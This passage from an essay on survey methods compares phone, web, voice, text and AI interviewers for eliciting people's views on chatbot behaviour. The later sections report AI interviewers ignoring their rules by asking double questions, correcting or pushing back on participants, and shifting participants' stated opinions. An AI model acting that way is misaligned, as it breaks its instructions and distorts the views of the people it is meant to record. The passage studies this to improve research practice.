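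R = T(1 − d) + (1 − T)f.

If f is zero, R cannot exceed T, so the higher of two results is always at least as close to T as the lower one, but if f is above zero, R can exceed T.

Suppose a survey asks whether a chatbot should tell jokes about religious minorities when a user requests them, and 20% of people really think it should (the numbers here are invented). By phone, 30% of those people hide their view and nobody else says yes, so the result is 14%. On the web, only 10% of them hide it, but 10% of everyone else also says yes, because they click carelessly or enjoy being provocative, so the result is 26%. The web figure is nearly twice the phone figure, but both are six points from the true one.

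The formula also works only if there is a true share to find, and there may not be one if people form their views while answering. To apply the rule to values, a developer therefore has to argue that people already had a view, that the interviewer made them hide it, and that few people on the web gave the same answer without meaning it. Some of this can be tested. Attention checks can show how many web respondents answer carelessly. The developer can also ask a separate group which answer sounds more respectable, since concealment should produce a gap between interview and web answers mainly where people agree on which one does. Even then, the argument supports the web form only as a measure of private conviction, not of what people would defend in public.

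Pew Research Center cites earlier research in which self-administered surveys were generally more accurate when the true answer was known, but says there is no way to tell which answer was closer to the truth for most of the differences it found. Barry Schouten of Statistics Netherlands, in a presentation included in Silverwood and colleagues, considers assuming that the truth lies halfway between the media. In his example from a Dutch health survey, 78.5% of web respondents rated their health as good. Adjusting to the face-to-face standard raises this to 85.3%, and adjusting to the midpoint raises it to 81.9%. The midpoint is also a convention, but it doesn't treat either medium as correct by default.

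### What interviewers do better

Interviewers are most useful when the task is hard. Hope and colleagues asked people to rank six places, from their own street to Europe, by how important each was to them. On the web, 49% gave the same rank to at least two places, compared with 18% of people with an interviewer present. When people ranked seven possible improvements to their neighbourhood, the figures were 29% and 16%. Developers often ask for rankings of chatbot replies, which take longer to read than the names of places. A modern web form can reject duplicate ranks, but a confused participant may then enter any order it accepts. An interviewer can notice the confusion and explain the task.

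Interviewers can also hold people's attention for longer. The European Values Study takes about an hour face to face, whereas Luijkx and colleagues cite a recommended limit of around 20 minutes for web surveys. Four countries therefore tried a split questionnaire. Everyone answered a core set of questions and two of four thematic blocks, and each of the six possible pairs of blocks was given to some respondents. A developer with a long list of hard cases could divide them the same way instead of hiring interviewers, but would get fewer answers to each case.

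Some people are also easier to reach through an interviewer. Pew Research Center notes that telephone surveys have done better than many web surveys at including people who are struggling financially, have little education or belong to linguistic minorities. In its own experiment, panel members who had skipped earlier surveys were more likely to take part by phone (44%) than on the web (32%). Even among internet users, 40% of the web group were heavy users of social media, compared with 30% of the phone group. This matters for questions about AI because heavy users of technology may want different things from a chatbot.

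Christmann (2019) notes that response rates in face-to-face surveys are falling, so sending an interviewer does not guarantee that people will take part. But someone who cannot read cannot fill in a form alone, and Christmann lists literacy among the reasons face-to-face interviewing is the standard for international surveys. A person who reads with difficulty might have clear views on how a chatbot should treat her but be unable to compare four long replies on a screen.

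A developer can keep much of this help without having the interviewer hear every answer. The interviewer can explain the task, work through an example and then hand over a tablet for the sensitive questions. The Dutch health survey that Schouten discusses uses self-completion for heavy drinking and drug use. When Statistics Netherlands re-interviewed people to estimate the measurement effects, it found a difference of only about half a point on each of those items, compared with 5.8 points on whether people rated their own health as good. The handover may not fully explain the small differences, since smoking also showed almost no effect and is not listed among the self-completed items. It is still a sensible design to try first for a developer who needs both comprehension and privacy.

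## Choosing between voice and text

Giving participants a tablet for the sensitive questions removes the human listener, but it also has them tap their answers instead of saying them. An AI developer can separate these two changes because software can now conduct a spoken interview without a human listener. The developer must choose whether participants speak or type their answers and, if they are judging an AI's replies, whether they hear or read them. Evidence on one choice is of little use for the other, since someone who happily talks for five minutes may still dislike listening to a long reply.

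### Set questions by phone and by text message

Kreuter and her colleagues compared an interviewer, a recording and a web form. Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015), in *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, added a human interviewer who communicates only in writing. In spring 2012 they recruited iPhone users online and randomly assigned them to a phone call or text messages, in each case with either a professional interviewer or an automated system. The 634 people in the analysis answered the same 32 questions, and those who texted replied with just a letter or a number.

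People reported an average of 50.7 apps on their phones by text and 42.8 by voice, and an average of 480 songs by text and 692 by voice. They also rounded less by text. They were less likely to give a number ending in 0 or 5, whether a person or a machine was asking. Time pressure is a likely reason, because people who texted slowly rounded less than those who texted fast. A developer who asks people to rate a chatbot's reply aloud from 1 to 100 will probably get many round numbers, such as 70 and 80.

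Texting also led people to admit more. For example, 46% of people who texted said they had ever been smokers, compared with 37% of those who spoke, and 25% said they exercised less than once a week, compared with 13%. People disclosed more to the automated systems than to the human interviewers, too, and Schober and colleagues found no sign that either effect depended on the other. Speaking aloud and having a human interviewer therefore both seem to make people disclose less, as in Kreuter and her colleagues' study, so an AI interviewer that talks would remove only part of the pressure to look good.

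The participants were volunteers answering questions about facts and habits. The interview also included seven questions about how strongly they favoured or opposed something, but the analysis used these only to check for satisficing (answering with little effort). Text respondents had about half the odds of giving the same answer to at least six of the seven, though the confidence interval barely excludes no difference. The experiment therefore shows that people answer more carefully and candidly by text, but not whether they express different opinions.

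### Answering in one's own words

Many exercises about AI ask open questions. In *We Need to Talk*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza (2024) report three randomised trials in Italy in which people answered such questions either by typing or by recording a voice message. One trial, in April 2023, covered people's opinions on the spread of AI and its advantages and disadvantages. The other two covered pensions and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

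Across 7,766 answers, people typed about 11 words on average and spoke about 25. When they spoke, they repeated themselves more, used a simpler vocabulary, and were more likely to use first-person verbs and mention their own experience. Galasso and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether each answer was highly informative, for instance because it gave reasons or examples, and told it to ignore length. ChatGPT rated about 12% of typed answers and 21% of spoken ones highly informative. A longer answer has more room for reasons even if ChatGPT ignored length, so this mostly confirms that people elaborate more when they talk. All these differences also appeared in the AI trial on its own.

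In a German smartphone experiment on more sensitive subjects, people also used more words and raised more topics when they spoke than when they typed. Höhne, Gavras and Claassen (2024), in *Typing or Speaking?*, asked 1,001 people four open questions, including what they thought about Germany not always deporting refugees who commit crimes.

The longest answers come from *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026). In autumn 2025 an AI interviewed people in Germany about migration policy for around ten minutes, starting with a broad question and following up on what they said. The researchers randomly assigned 1,039 people to a voice interview, a typed chat or a free choice between the two. The analysis covers only 571 of them. The researchers could not match about a quarter of the interviews to the accompanying survey, because participants had to type in an ID number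 themselves, and they excluded interviews with fewer than five participant turns.

| Measure | Voice | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Words per participant, mean | 609 | 300 |
| Words per participant, median | 556 | 222 |
| Words per minute, mean | 52.5 | 21.1 |
| Length of interview in minutes, median | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Words per sentence, mean | 17.9 | 29.3 |
| Words per sentence, median | 17.3 | 19.0 |

People said about twice as much when speaking as when typing, in roughly the same time. Wuttke and colleagues conclude that typing leads to "deeper elaboration" because typed answers had longer sentences and harder language. The sentence-length evidence is less convincing, because a few people with very long sentences account for most of the difference in the means. The median typist's sentences were only about two words longer than the median speaker's. Typing also seems to tire people, since typed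 answers shortened much more than spoken ones after about the tenth turn. Developers should therefore ask the most important questions early in a typed interview.

These differences may have causes other than speech. The voice and chat interviewers ran on different OpenAI models. People could interrupt the voice interviewer, which also had instructions to use filler words such as "um" and to match the participant's pace. Wuttke and colleagues therefore describe their results as a comparison of two systems, not as the effect of voice alone. The two groups in the table also include people who chose their medium, and talkative people may be more likely to choose voice.

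Spoken answers usually need transcribing, which can add errors. Accented speech can be harder to transcribe. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain et al., 2025) cites word error rates of around 5% for the best English systems and around 11% for live transcription. At those rates, a 609-word interview would contain between 30 and 66 wrong words. Most would be harmless, but transcribing "shouldn't" as "should" reverses the answer. Galasso and colleagues checked every transcript by hand, and a developer should at least check the answers it plans to quote or turn into rules.

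People can reread and edit a typed answer, but in the Italian trials they had to re-record a spoken answer from the start to change it. *New avenues in survey data collection*, which reports an earlier smartphone experiment with 2,402 people, describes typed answers as intentional and conscious, and spoken ones as intuitive and spontaneous. If that is right, voice suits developers who want first reactions, and typing suits those who want considered judgement. But this is an interpretation of how the answers read, and typed answers can also be short because typing is a chore.

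### People who leave rather than speak

Before comparing people's answers in each medium, a developer has to consider which participants stayed to answer. The table shows the share of people who started and then left. For the German smartphone experiment, it counts only those who left before the first open question.

| Experiment | What speaking involved | Left when asked to type | Left when asked to speak |
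|---|---|---|---|
| Schober and colleagues | a phone call | 11% | 8% |
| Galasso and colleagues | recording voice messages | 2% | 35% |
| Höhne and colleagues | recording voice messages on a smartphone | 24% | 51% |

Having to speak did not make people quit phone interviews they had begun, though these people had volunteered and expected a $20 reward. Among those whom a human interviewer contacted, 72% completed the interview by text and 52% by voice, so people seem more willing to start an interview by text. Far more people quit when they had to record themselves for an online survey. In the German experiment, many of those who stayed skipped questions. Fewer than a third of the people who started the voice version answered any given open question, compared with about three quarters of those who started the typed version.

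In the AI interviews on migration, dropout was concentrated among people assigned to voice. Technical trouble probably contributed, since about 44% of voice participants reported at least minor problems giving their answers, compared with 21% of chat participants. When people could choose, 249 out of 346 chose to type. Those who chose voice liked it, however, and afterwards strongly preferred the AI interview to an ordinary survey.

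This dropout can produce a selection effect. Suppose, with invented opinions but the Italian completion rates, that 98% of people finish a typed survey and 65% finish a spoken one, and that everyone who finishes the spoken survey would also have finished the typed one. About a third of the people who finish the typed survey would then have left if they had been asked to speak. If 60% of the willing speakers want a blunt chatbot but only 45% of the others do, the spoken survey gives 60% and the typed survey gives

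0.66 × 60% + 0.34 × 45% ≈ 55%.

Selection alone accounts for the five-point difference between the two surveys. Galasso and colleagues found that men, people who had not retired and people who considered themselves good with technology were somewhat more likely to finish when they had to speak. The differences were small and statistically weak, but comfort with technology might be related to particular views on AI.

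Letting people choose voice or text should keep more of them in the exercise, so it is probably the best policy for a developer who wants to hear from as many people as possible. But it makes the two media harder to compare, because different people will choose each one. A developer who wants a comparison could first ask everyone to record a test sentence, then randomly assign those who manage it to voice or text. The result would apply only to people who are willing and able to speak, but dropout would distort it much less.

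### Judging replies by ear

*Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to test whether people judge a chatbot's replies differently when they hear them rather than read them. Participants either read or heard GPT-4's replies to 80 everyday requests, such as how to start running, and rated them from 0 to 2 on several qualities.

Listeners and readers gave nearly the same ratings for relevance, helpfulness and correctness, but these ratings were all at least 1.95 out of 2, so the scale left almost no room for a difference to appear. Listeners were less happy than readers with the length of the replies (1.44 compared with 1.70), the amount of information and how easy the replies were to understand. Nearly all the complaints about length were that the reply was too long.

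Cho and colleagues then had people pick the reply they preferred in each of more than 20,000 pairs, by listening alone, and used the choices to train two small models. The training, combined with instructions based on advice for radio presenters, produced replies that listeners liked at least as much as the original model's in about three quarters of comparisons. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar project for Japanese speech. The trained model scored higher than the original on a test of spoken replies (3.44, compared with 2.91) but slightly lower on the written version (3.78, compared with 3.97). So training a model on listeners' preferences may make it slightly worse for readers.

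In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned 94 American raters to read AI replies or hear a synthetic voice speak them. The replies came from 100 PRISM exchanges, each with two replies from AI models. Both groups read the earlier conversation on a screen, then got the two replies one after the other. They scored each reply from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the numbers, then chose the reply they preferred or declared a tie. About nine people in each medium scored each reply.

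Readers and listeners gave the same reply the higher average score in only 53 of the 100 exchanges, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. Broukhim and colleagues found no average shift towards either reply, but this is weak evidence that the medium has no effect. Which reply counts as the first seems arbitrary, so large shifts in opposite directions could average to zero.

Listeners also scored replies about six points higher on the slider than readers did, so a developer should not compare one model's spoken ratings with another model's written ones. Listeners scored their favourite reply an average of 28 points above the other, with a median gap of 20. For readers, the average gap was 42 points and the median was 34. A developer who treated gaps of 20 points or less as ties would therefore discard about half of listeners' stated preferences, but far fewer of readers'.

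Longer replies got higher scores in both media, but the advantage was about 40% larger for readers than for listeners. This difference is only just statistically significant, though it fits what Cho and colleagues found. Both groups also scored the second reply about three points higher. This recency effect was no stronger for listeners, which suggests that it comes from presenting replies one at a time and not from sound.

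### How much of the disagreement is noise

The 53% agreement between readers and listeners is hard to interpret without knowing how often two groups of readers would agree with each other. In an appendix, Broukhim and colleagues report this baseline for 30 of the prompts. They repeatedly split the raters within each medium into random halves and checked whether both halves preferred the same reply. The halves agreed 54% of the time for readers and 56% for listeners, but both estimates are very uncertain, with intervals from 43% to about 70%. By this measure, readers and listeners disagreed only slightly more than readers disagreed among themselves.

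Each half contained only four or five raters per reply, so its averages were noisier than those of a full panel of nine. A rough calculation can allow for this. Call the difference between the average scores of the two replies a panel's preference. If two panels' preferences have a correlation of r, and follow a bell curve centred on zero, the panels favour the same reply with probability

P(same winner) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

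The split-half results imply a correlation of about 0.14 for readers and 0.20 for listeners. Doubling the size of the panels raises a correlation from r to 2r / (1 + r), which gives 0.24 and 0.33. If hearing the replies made no difference, the full panels of readers and listeners would have a correlation of about √(0.24 × 0.33) = 0.28 and would favour the same reply in about 59 exchanges out of 100. Chance can easily move that count by ten in either direction, so a result of 53 could be entirely due to noise.

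The true baseline may be higher than 59, because raters agreed less on those 30 prompts than on the full set. But ratings on the full set were noisy too. A single rater favoured the same reply as the panel only about 60% of the time, even though the panel's average included that rater's score.

Analysing all the individual scores gives better evidence that the medium matters than just counting winners. Broukhim and colleagues found that the effect of hearing the replies clearly varied between prompts by more than noise in the ratings would explain, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the medium shifted the difference between the two replies by more than 13 points on about a third of prompts. A shift of that size can reverse a narrow preference but rarely a strong one, and readers and listeners did agree more often when both groups had a clear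 favourite. Hearing a reply therefore changes some judgements, but the 53% figure probably exaggerates how many.

The prompts with the biggest differences suggest that listeners mind extra material more than readers do because they can't skip it. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred a reply with three facts, while listeners preferred one with a single fact, and one listener complained that the longer reply "went off course". In another case, a reply recommended something to watch, then rambled into an imaginary conversation. Readers barely marked it down, but listeners scored it 34, compared with 75 for the alternative. These are the most extreme cases out of 100, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find smaller differences.

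Having to remember the conversation may also matter. Readers and listeners favoured different replies in 68% of the 40 exchanges where the user's last message couldn't be understood without the earlier ones, compared with 35% of the other exchanges. Listeners had to connect what they heard to earlier messages they had read, which is not how people normally talk to a voice assistant.

### The sound of the voice

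"Audio" can mean many different voices, so Broukhim and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three others, using the same words and 48 new raters for 30 of the prompts. With two of the voices, the average score gap among raters who named a favourite was again smaller for listeners (28 and 26 points) than for readers (41 points). With the third voice, which varied its pitch almost twice as much as the original, listeners' average gap rose to 37 points.

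The researchers estimate that this livelier voice closed about 61% of the difference between listening and reading. That figure is uncertain because the direct comparison of the two voices was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The livelier voice also spoke faster and came from different software, so its pitch may not be the reason.

In a further test, raters heard the earlier conversation as well as the replies. Score gaps remained small when one voice read both sides, but were close to the readers' when the user and the AI had different voices. Nearly half of the raters in the one-voice version hardly used the scale, which by itself would shrink the gaps, but the gaps were still small among the slower half of the one-voice raters, who did distinguish between replies.

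A flat voice may therefore explain some, but probably not all, of the difference between hearing replies and reading them. A developer should test replies in the voice its product will use and record which one. If it later replaces the voice, it should check whether the old ratings still hold before reusing them. None of these experiments tested different accents or recordings of real people.

### Whether people express different values

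People say more when they speak than when they type, and they judge long or messy replies more harshly when they hear them than when they read them. Neither finding shows that the medium changes how they want an AI to behave. For example, someone who types "it should be honest" holds the same view as someone who spends a minute explaining aloud why honesty matters.

The experiments on sensitive questions come closer to testing opinions. Höhne and colleagues measured how positive or negative the words in each answer were and found no difference between spoken and typed answers, even on deporting refugees. In the earlier experiment, with 2,402 people and less sensitive political topics, spoken answers were more extreme in both directions. The results may conflict because the topics differed, or because so many people dropped out when they had to speak. Tone is also a poor guide to someone's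 position, because a person furious that Germany deports too many refugees can sound as negative as one furious that it deports too few.

*Evaluating political parties* (Gavras and Höhne, 2022) used a better kind of test, criterion validity, which is how well an answer lines up with another measure it should be related to. Spoken answers about political parties did somewhat better than typed ones, which hints that speaking may bring out people's political feelings more clearly. However, about 45% of people who had to speak quit the survey, compared with 13% of those who had to type.

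The clearest difference in what people proposed comes from the Italian trial on pensions. Galasso and colleagues asked at what age people should be allowed to retire. People who typed were more likely to propose a single rule for everyone, while people who spoke were more likely to say that it should depend on a worker's job or social position. This could reflect a different idea of fairness, or just that longer answers have more room for exceptions. Either way, a developer would draft different rules from the typed answers than from the spoken ones. For example, people who typed that a chatbot should never discuss suicide methods might have made an exception for nurses if they had been speaking. Asking everyone a follow-up question about exceptions would help show whether the two groups really disagree.

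No one has yet compared the positions people take in AI interviews by voice and by text. Wuttke and colleagues registered a plan to test whether people gave more authentic opinions in the chat than by voice, but did not run the test. They compared the topics people raised across parties, not across media. Their planned test relied on people's own reports of how accurate their answers were, and someone who softens an opinion to sound nicer may not admit it or even notice. The data are open, so other researchers could compare the positions people took in each medium, although the dropout among people assigned to voice would make any difference hard to interpret.

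The study of heard and read replies was not designed to test values either. Broukhim and colleagues left out the PRISM conversations that were meant to be controversial, then removed anything offensive, discriminatory or distressing. They also excluded refusals and other safety cases, and warn against applying their results to such cases. The remaining data offer only hints about values. In explaining their choices, listeners were more likely to use the words "user" and "help", while readers more often wrote about "detail". Readers and listeners favoured different replies for 60% of requests for opinions or advice, compared with 36% of factual questions, but the type of request did not significantly predict the effect of the medium.

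Hearing a reply instead of reading it could matter less on contentious topics, because people with firm views might recognise the reply they agree with in any medium. Readers and listeners did agree more when their preferences were strong. But it could also matter more, because a lecture about drinking may feel more condescending when spoken, and a cruel joke may hurt more. A developer whose assistant will speak about such topics needs to have people listen to replies on those topics, because ratings of fish facts and film recommendations cannot show which effect to expect.

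## Using an AI interviewer

An AI interviewer can follow up on what people say, as a good human interviewer does, without a human hearing the answers. It is also cheap enough that a developer can ask thousands of people to explain in their own words how a chatbot should behave. But the AI chooses what to ask next and often decides what each answer meant, and both can change the result.

### From the interview plan to the percentages

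Suppose an AI interviewer asks whether a chatbot should urge a smoker to quit, and a participant types that it mostly shouldn't unless the smoker asks. The interviewer replies that this makes sense, asks why, sums up her view as "chatbots should respect people's choices" and files the interview under "autonomy". None of these steps is unreasonable, but the summary and label leave out her "mostly" and any exceptions she had in mind.

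Anthropic (2025) built an interviewer on Claude and gave it the researchers' goals and hypotheses. Claude drafted the questions and the researchers edited them. Giving the model a hypothesis can influence which questions it drafts. Claude then conducted typed interviews of 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to the replies. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) gave their AI less freedom. The researchers wrote the main questions, and the AI could only reword them, skip any it judged the participant had already answered, and add follow-ups.

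Even a brief acknowledgement from an AI interviewer can affect people's answers. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) told their chatbot to acknowledge replies neutrally, because encouragement can signal approval. One participant still said that its friendly questions "made me feel seen" and made them more willing to share. Warmth may lead people to say more while also suggesting which answers are welcome.

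AI interviewers don't always follow their instructions. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, told their AI interviewer to avoid leading questions, ask one question at a time and stop after three follow-ups. It broke these rules in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. Only a little over 60% of people who got a double question answered both parts. A second AI flagged the interviewer for correcting participants in about 6% of interviews and pushing back in about 5%, though many of the flagged cases were harmless requests for examples.

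The same instructions can also work differently in another model, so a developer that upgrades its model halfway through a study in effect changes interviewers. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their instructions with GPT-5 shortly before their study, the interviewer lost focus and asked too many questions, so they returned to GPT-4o.

People tend to accept the summary they are offered, so reading a person's view back to them is a weak check on whether the interviewer understood it. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested this in an experiment with 1,800 Americans. For one group, a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the participant whether the category was right. Participants confirmed at least 92% of its proposals on every question, while human coders who read samples of the answers agreed with between 61% and 91%. Participants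 know best what they meant, so the coders may have made some of the errors. But participants chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders chose it for 10% to 40% of answers, which suggests that many participants said yes without considering whether the category fit. Offering several possible summaries would make agreement less automatic.

After the interviews, an AI usually sorts the transcripts into themes. Austin and colleagues asked one to list the main reasons people gave for letting undocumented immigrants stay in the United States, and to say how common each was. It rated family and humanitarian concerns as highly common and the lack of a criminal record as moderately common. When the AI labelled the comments one by one and the researchers counted the labels, the shares were 13.5% for family and humanitarian concerns and 48.6% for the lack of a criminal record. About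 1% of the labels were clearly wrong in a check of 300. A developer should therefore have the AI label every interview and then count the labels, rather than ask it for an overall impression.

### Choosing the follow-up question

Jacobsen and colleagues compared four kinds of follow-up question, or probe. They recruited 64 Americans to talk with a chatbot about stress caused by technology. Each person received one kind of probe, with 16 people per kind.

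| Probe | Follow-up when someone says technology is stressful | Answers collected | Seemed repetitive (1–7) | Own answers felt accurate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What were you doing when you felt stressed? | 317 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Idiographic | Can you give a recent example? | 228 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Clarifying | What does "stressful" mean to you? | 338 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Explanatory | Why do you think it is stressful? | 404 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

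Each person had three conversations, about their experiences, what they wanted from future technology, and a phone feature that silences notifications. The researchers rated how relevant, specific and clear each answer was. Overall, answers to requests for an example were rated highest, and answers to "why" questions lowest. In their statistical model, an answer to a request for an example had about eight times the odds of a higher relevance rating than an answer to a "why" question. They found no detectable difference among the four probes in how much information the answers contained, which they measured by how many uncommon words people used.

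These results are tentative because each probe had only 16 participants. Jacobsen and colleagues also recruited the four groups separately instead of randomly assigning people from one pool. Participants decided when to stop, and those who got "why" questions answered more questions, so the repetition may have worn them out.

The finding matters to AI developers because "why" is a natural question to ask about values. Asking for an example instead would probably produce more concrete answers, but it could also change the opinion. Under Zaller and Feldman's model, someone who has just recalled a chatbot lecturing her about wine may want fewer warnings than she would have a minute earlier. In one of Jacobsen and colleagues' conversations, a participant called technology an escape, then remarked on the irony that technology is so hard to escape. A form with a single text box would have recorded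 only the first remark.

### Whether the interview changes the opinion

Austin and colleagues, a team based partly at Ohio State University, tested directly whether an AI interview changes people's opinions. In December 2024 they randomly assigned 2,243 Americans from an online panel to one of five versions of a survey about legal status for undocumented immigrants and about tariffs. People either

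- answered two multiple-choice questions only,
- answered them and typed a reply to a fixed question asking why,
- answered them and then discussed each with an AI,
- discussed each issue with an AI before answering, or
- had only the AI interviews.

Later in the survey, after questions about personality and politics, everyone answered the two multiple-choice questions again.

People who talked to the AI first were more supportive of legal status for immigrants, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). That is about 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to about nine percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Their answers about tariffs did not shift.

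The AI may not have caused the shift on immigration. Before answering, this group also read a sentence that nobody else saw, which began "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through". No group wrote its reasons in a fixed text box before its first answer. The shift could have come from the AI's questions, from giving reasons of any kind, or from the invitation to sum up.

The comparison is cleaner among people who answered before explaining themselves. By the end of the survey, those who had talked to the AI were 13 percentage points more likely to have changed their answer on immigration than those who had explained nothing, and 8 points more likely on tariffs. For people who got the fixed "why" question, the increases were 6 and 3 points, though the 3-point increase could be chance. So explaining an opinion can lead people to change their answer, and an AI that keeps asking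 seems to make this more likely.

The changes tended to make opinions slightly more extreme. On immigration, answers moved away from the midpoint by 0.064 points more among people who talked to the AI than among those who explained nothing. This is equivalent to about six in every hundred people moving one step outward. The fixed question produced nearly the same estimate, 0.057, although its interval just includes zero. Any polarisation therefore seems to come mostly from asking people to justify their opinions rather than from using an AI interviewer.

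Immigration was a prominent issue in 2024, so many participants must already have had a view on it. If ten minutes of questions can change some of those views, opinions about when a chatbot should refuse a request are probably easier to change. That is a problem unless the developer wants people's judgement after reflection. Asking the multiple-choice question both before and after the interview would show how much each person's answer changed.

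But asking people to choose an answer before the interview can change what they say to the AI. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had already chosen an answer, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. Randomising the order would at least reveal such differences.

### Confiding in a machine or trying to impress it

People may be franker with an AI interviewer because no human is judging them. But if the AI seems human-like, they may try to make a good impression on it, as they would with a person.

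The best-known evidence that people are franker with a computer comes from a 2014 experiment by the social psychologist Gale Lucas and her colleagues. Hatmaker's *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor* describes how 239 adults came to a laboratory for a mock clinic interview with an animated "virtual human". Those told that they were speaking only to a computer disclosed more and were less afraid of doing so, according to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* The researchers attribute this to a sense that "no one is observing or judging". USC Today reports that people were more honest about their symptoms, however embarrassing. Open Minds' *Virtual Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder* describes later research with similar results, though one of the studies had only 29 participants.

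When Jacobsen and colleagues asked 64 participants whether there were topics they would rather disclose to a chatbot or to a human, 44 saw little difference, 14 favoured the chatbot and 6 favoured a human. Those who favoured the chatbot said it would not judge them. One who favoured a human worried that, while people eventually forget what they hear, "a chatbot will never forget".

Other experiments suggest that seeming human also encourages disclosure. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people told a chatbot more about themselves when they believed it was a person, though the effects were modest. Tirumala and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rhim and colleagues in which a more conversational survey chatbot led people to reveal more but also to give slightly more socially desirable answers.

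These findings are compatible, because people can reveal more about themselves without presenting themselves more honestly. A participant who feels comfortable with an interviewer may talk at length about her drinking and still understate how much she drinks. The studies also tested different things, since Lucas and her colleagues varied whether people believed a human was involved, while Rhim and colleagues varied how human the machine seemed. An interviewer that is plainly a machine and has no name or face might keep the benefit of people believing no human is involved and avoid some of the pressure to impress, but it might also get shorter answers.

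None of these studies asked people how AI should behave. Talking to a machine also does not make a person's answers private from its operator. Anthropic tells participants before each interview how it plans to use their responses. People who know that a company's researchers may read the transcript are not in the situation that made Lucas's participants frank.

An AI interviewer may reduce social desirability bias without producing better measurements. Causal Map (2026), a vendor of research software, cites a hiring study by Dukanovic and Krpan in which answers to a chatbot showed less of this bias but were worse at predicting outcomes. Some people may try to guess what the algorithm rewards instead of trying to please a human.

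### The same questions from a person and from an AI

Guven and colleagues compared AI and human interviewers, both using text. They randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed by a small open model or by one of two trained but non-expert people, who typed from the next room. The interviews were about asking for help with academic work, and the students knew who was interviewing them.

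The AI needed about 3 seconds to produce a follow-up, compared with 39 seconds for a person, so it asked 31 questions per interview instead of 14 and collected 65% more text. Students wrote 112 characters per answer to the AI and 150 to a person, though this difference could be chance. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, and the averages were 3.6 for the AI interviews and 3.8 for the human ones. The study is too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. Research that Wuttke and colleagues review also suggests that AI interviewers perform about as well as student interviewers but get less rich answers than experts do.

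Both groups could skip questions, but only students talking to the AI did. Five of those 20 students skipped 22 questions in total. Perhaps refusing a machine felt less rude, the interview felt more like a survey, or the AI's many follow-ups became tedious. If the first explanation is right, the freedom that helps some people confess to a machine may also lead others to skip questions. A developer should check which questions people skip before concluding that an AI interviewer gets franker answers.

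Barari and colleagues compared a chatbot interviewer with fixed questions. When the chatbot asked people to elaborate on what they thought was the country's most important problem, or on the state of the economy, their answers became more specific and contained more explanation. The chats took about six minutes instead of three, and the first probe caused an additional 2% to 3% of participants to quit. The categories people confirmed with the chatbot were about as common as in the other versions of the survey, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.88. This is mildly reassuring, but individual answers could still shift by several points even with correlations that high.

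### Anthropic's 1,250 interviews

Anthropic tested its interviewer by asking 1,250 professionals, recruited through crowdworking platforms, how they used AI at work. They comprised a general sample of 1,000, plus 125 people in creative jobs and 125 scientists. Many told Claude things they might not tell a colleague. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker described staying silent when a colleague said they hated AI. All 125 creatives wanted to stay in control of what they made, but one musician said, "I hate to admit it, but the plugin has most of the ..."

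Still, Anthropic warns that participants knew an AI was asking them about AI, which could have changed their answers. Psychologists call such cues about what a researcher might want to hear demand characteristics. The interviews were also text-only, so Claude could not hear sarcasm or hesitation. And people who work on online platforms may have more experience with AI than most workers, or like it more.

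In the interviews, 65% of participants described their use of AI as mainly augmentative, meaning that they worked on tasks together with it, and 35% described it as mainly automation, meaning that it did tasks for them. An earlier analysis of actual conversations with Claude found 47% augmentation and 49% automation. Anthropic suggests several explanations for the gap: the samples differed, people may use other companies' models for other tasks, and they may revise Claude's work after the chat ends. It also suggests that people may see their own use as more collaborative than it is, or describe it that way because it sounds better.

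The two figures also count different things, since one is a share of people and the other a share of tasks. Suppose that people who mainly collaborate with AI do so in 60% of their tasks, and everyone else does so in 25%. (These numbers are invented.) If everyone has the same number of tasks, the share of collaborative tasks is

0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 25% ≈ 48%,

which almost matches the usage data even though everybody answered truthfully. The gap therefore does not show that people misled the interviewer. Comparing each person's answers with that person's own conversations, with their consent, would be a better test. Anthropic planned something similar for scientists it supports, whose conversations it wanted to compare with the hopes they expressed in interviews.

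Almost 98% of participants in the pilot interviews rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, 97% gave similar ratings for how well the conversation captured their thoughts, and 99% would recommend the format. These figures show that people tolerate AI interviews, which matters for recruitment, but are weak evidence that their answers are valid. Similarly, *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) uses its own questionnaire to support claims about comfort and clarity but not about accuracy or completeness.

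Other experiments show that satisfaction does not always reflect validity. In Austin and colleagues' study, including an AI interview lowered satisfaction by only 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, which could be due to chance, even though the interviews changed some people's answers. Jacobsen and colleagues' participants felt that they had described themselves accurately whichever probe they got, even the "why" questions, which produced the least relevant answers. A person can also enjoy a conversation because the interviewer seemed to agree with her.

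### When a developer's model asks about the developer's product

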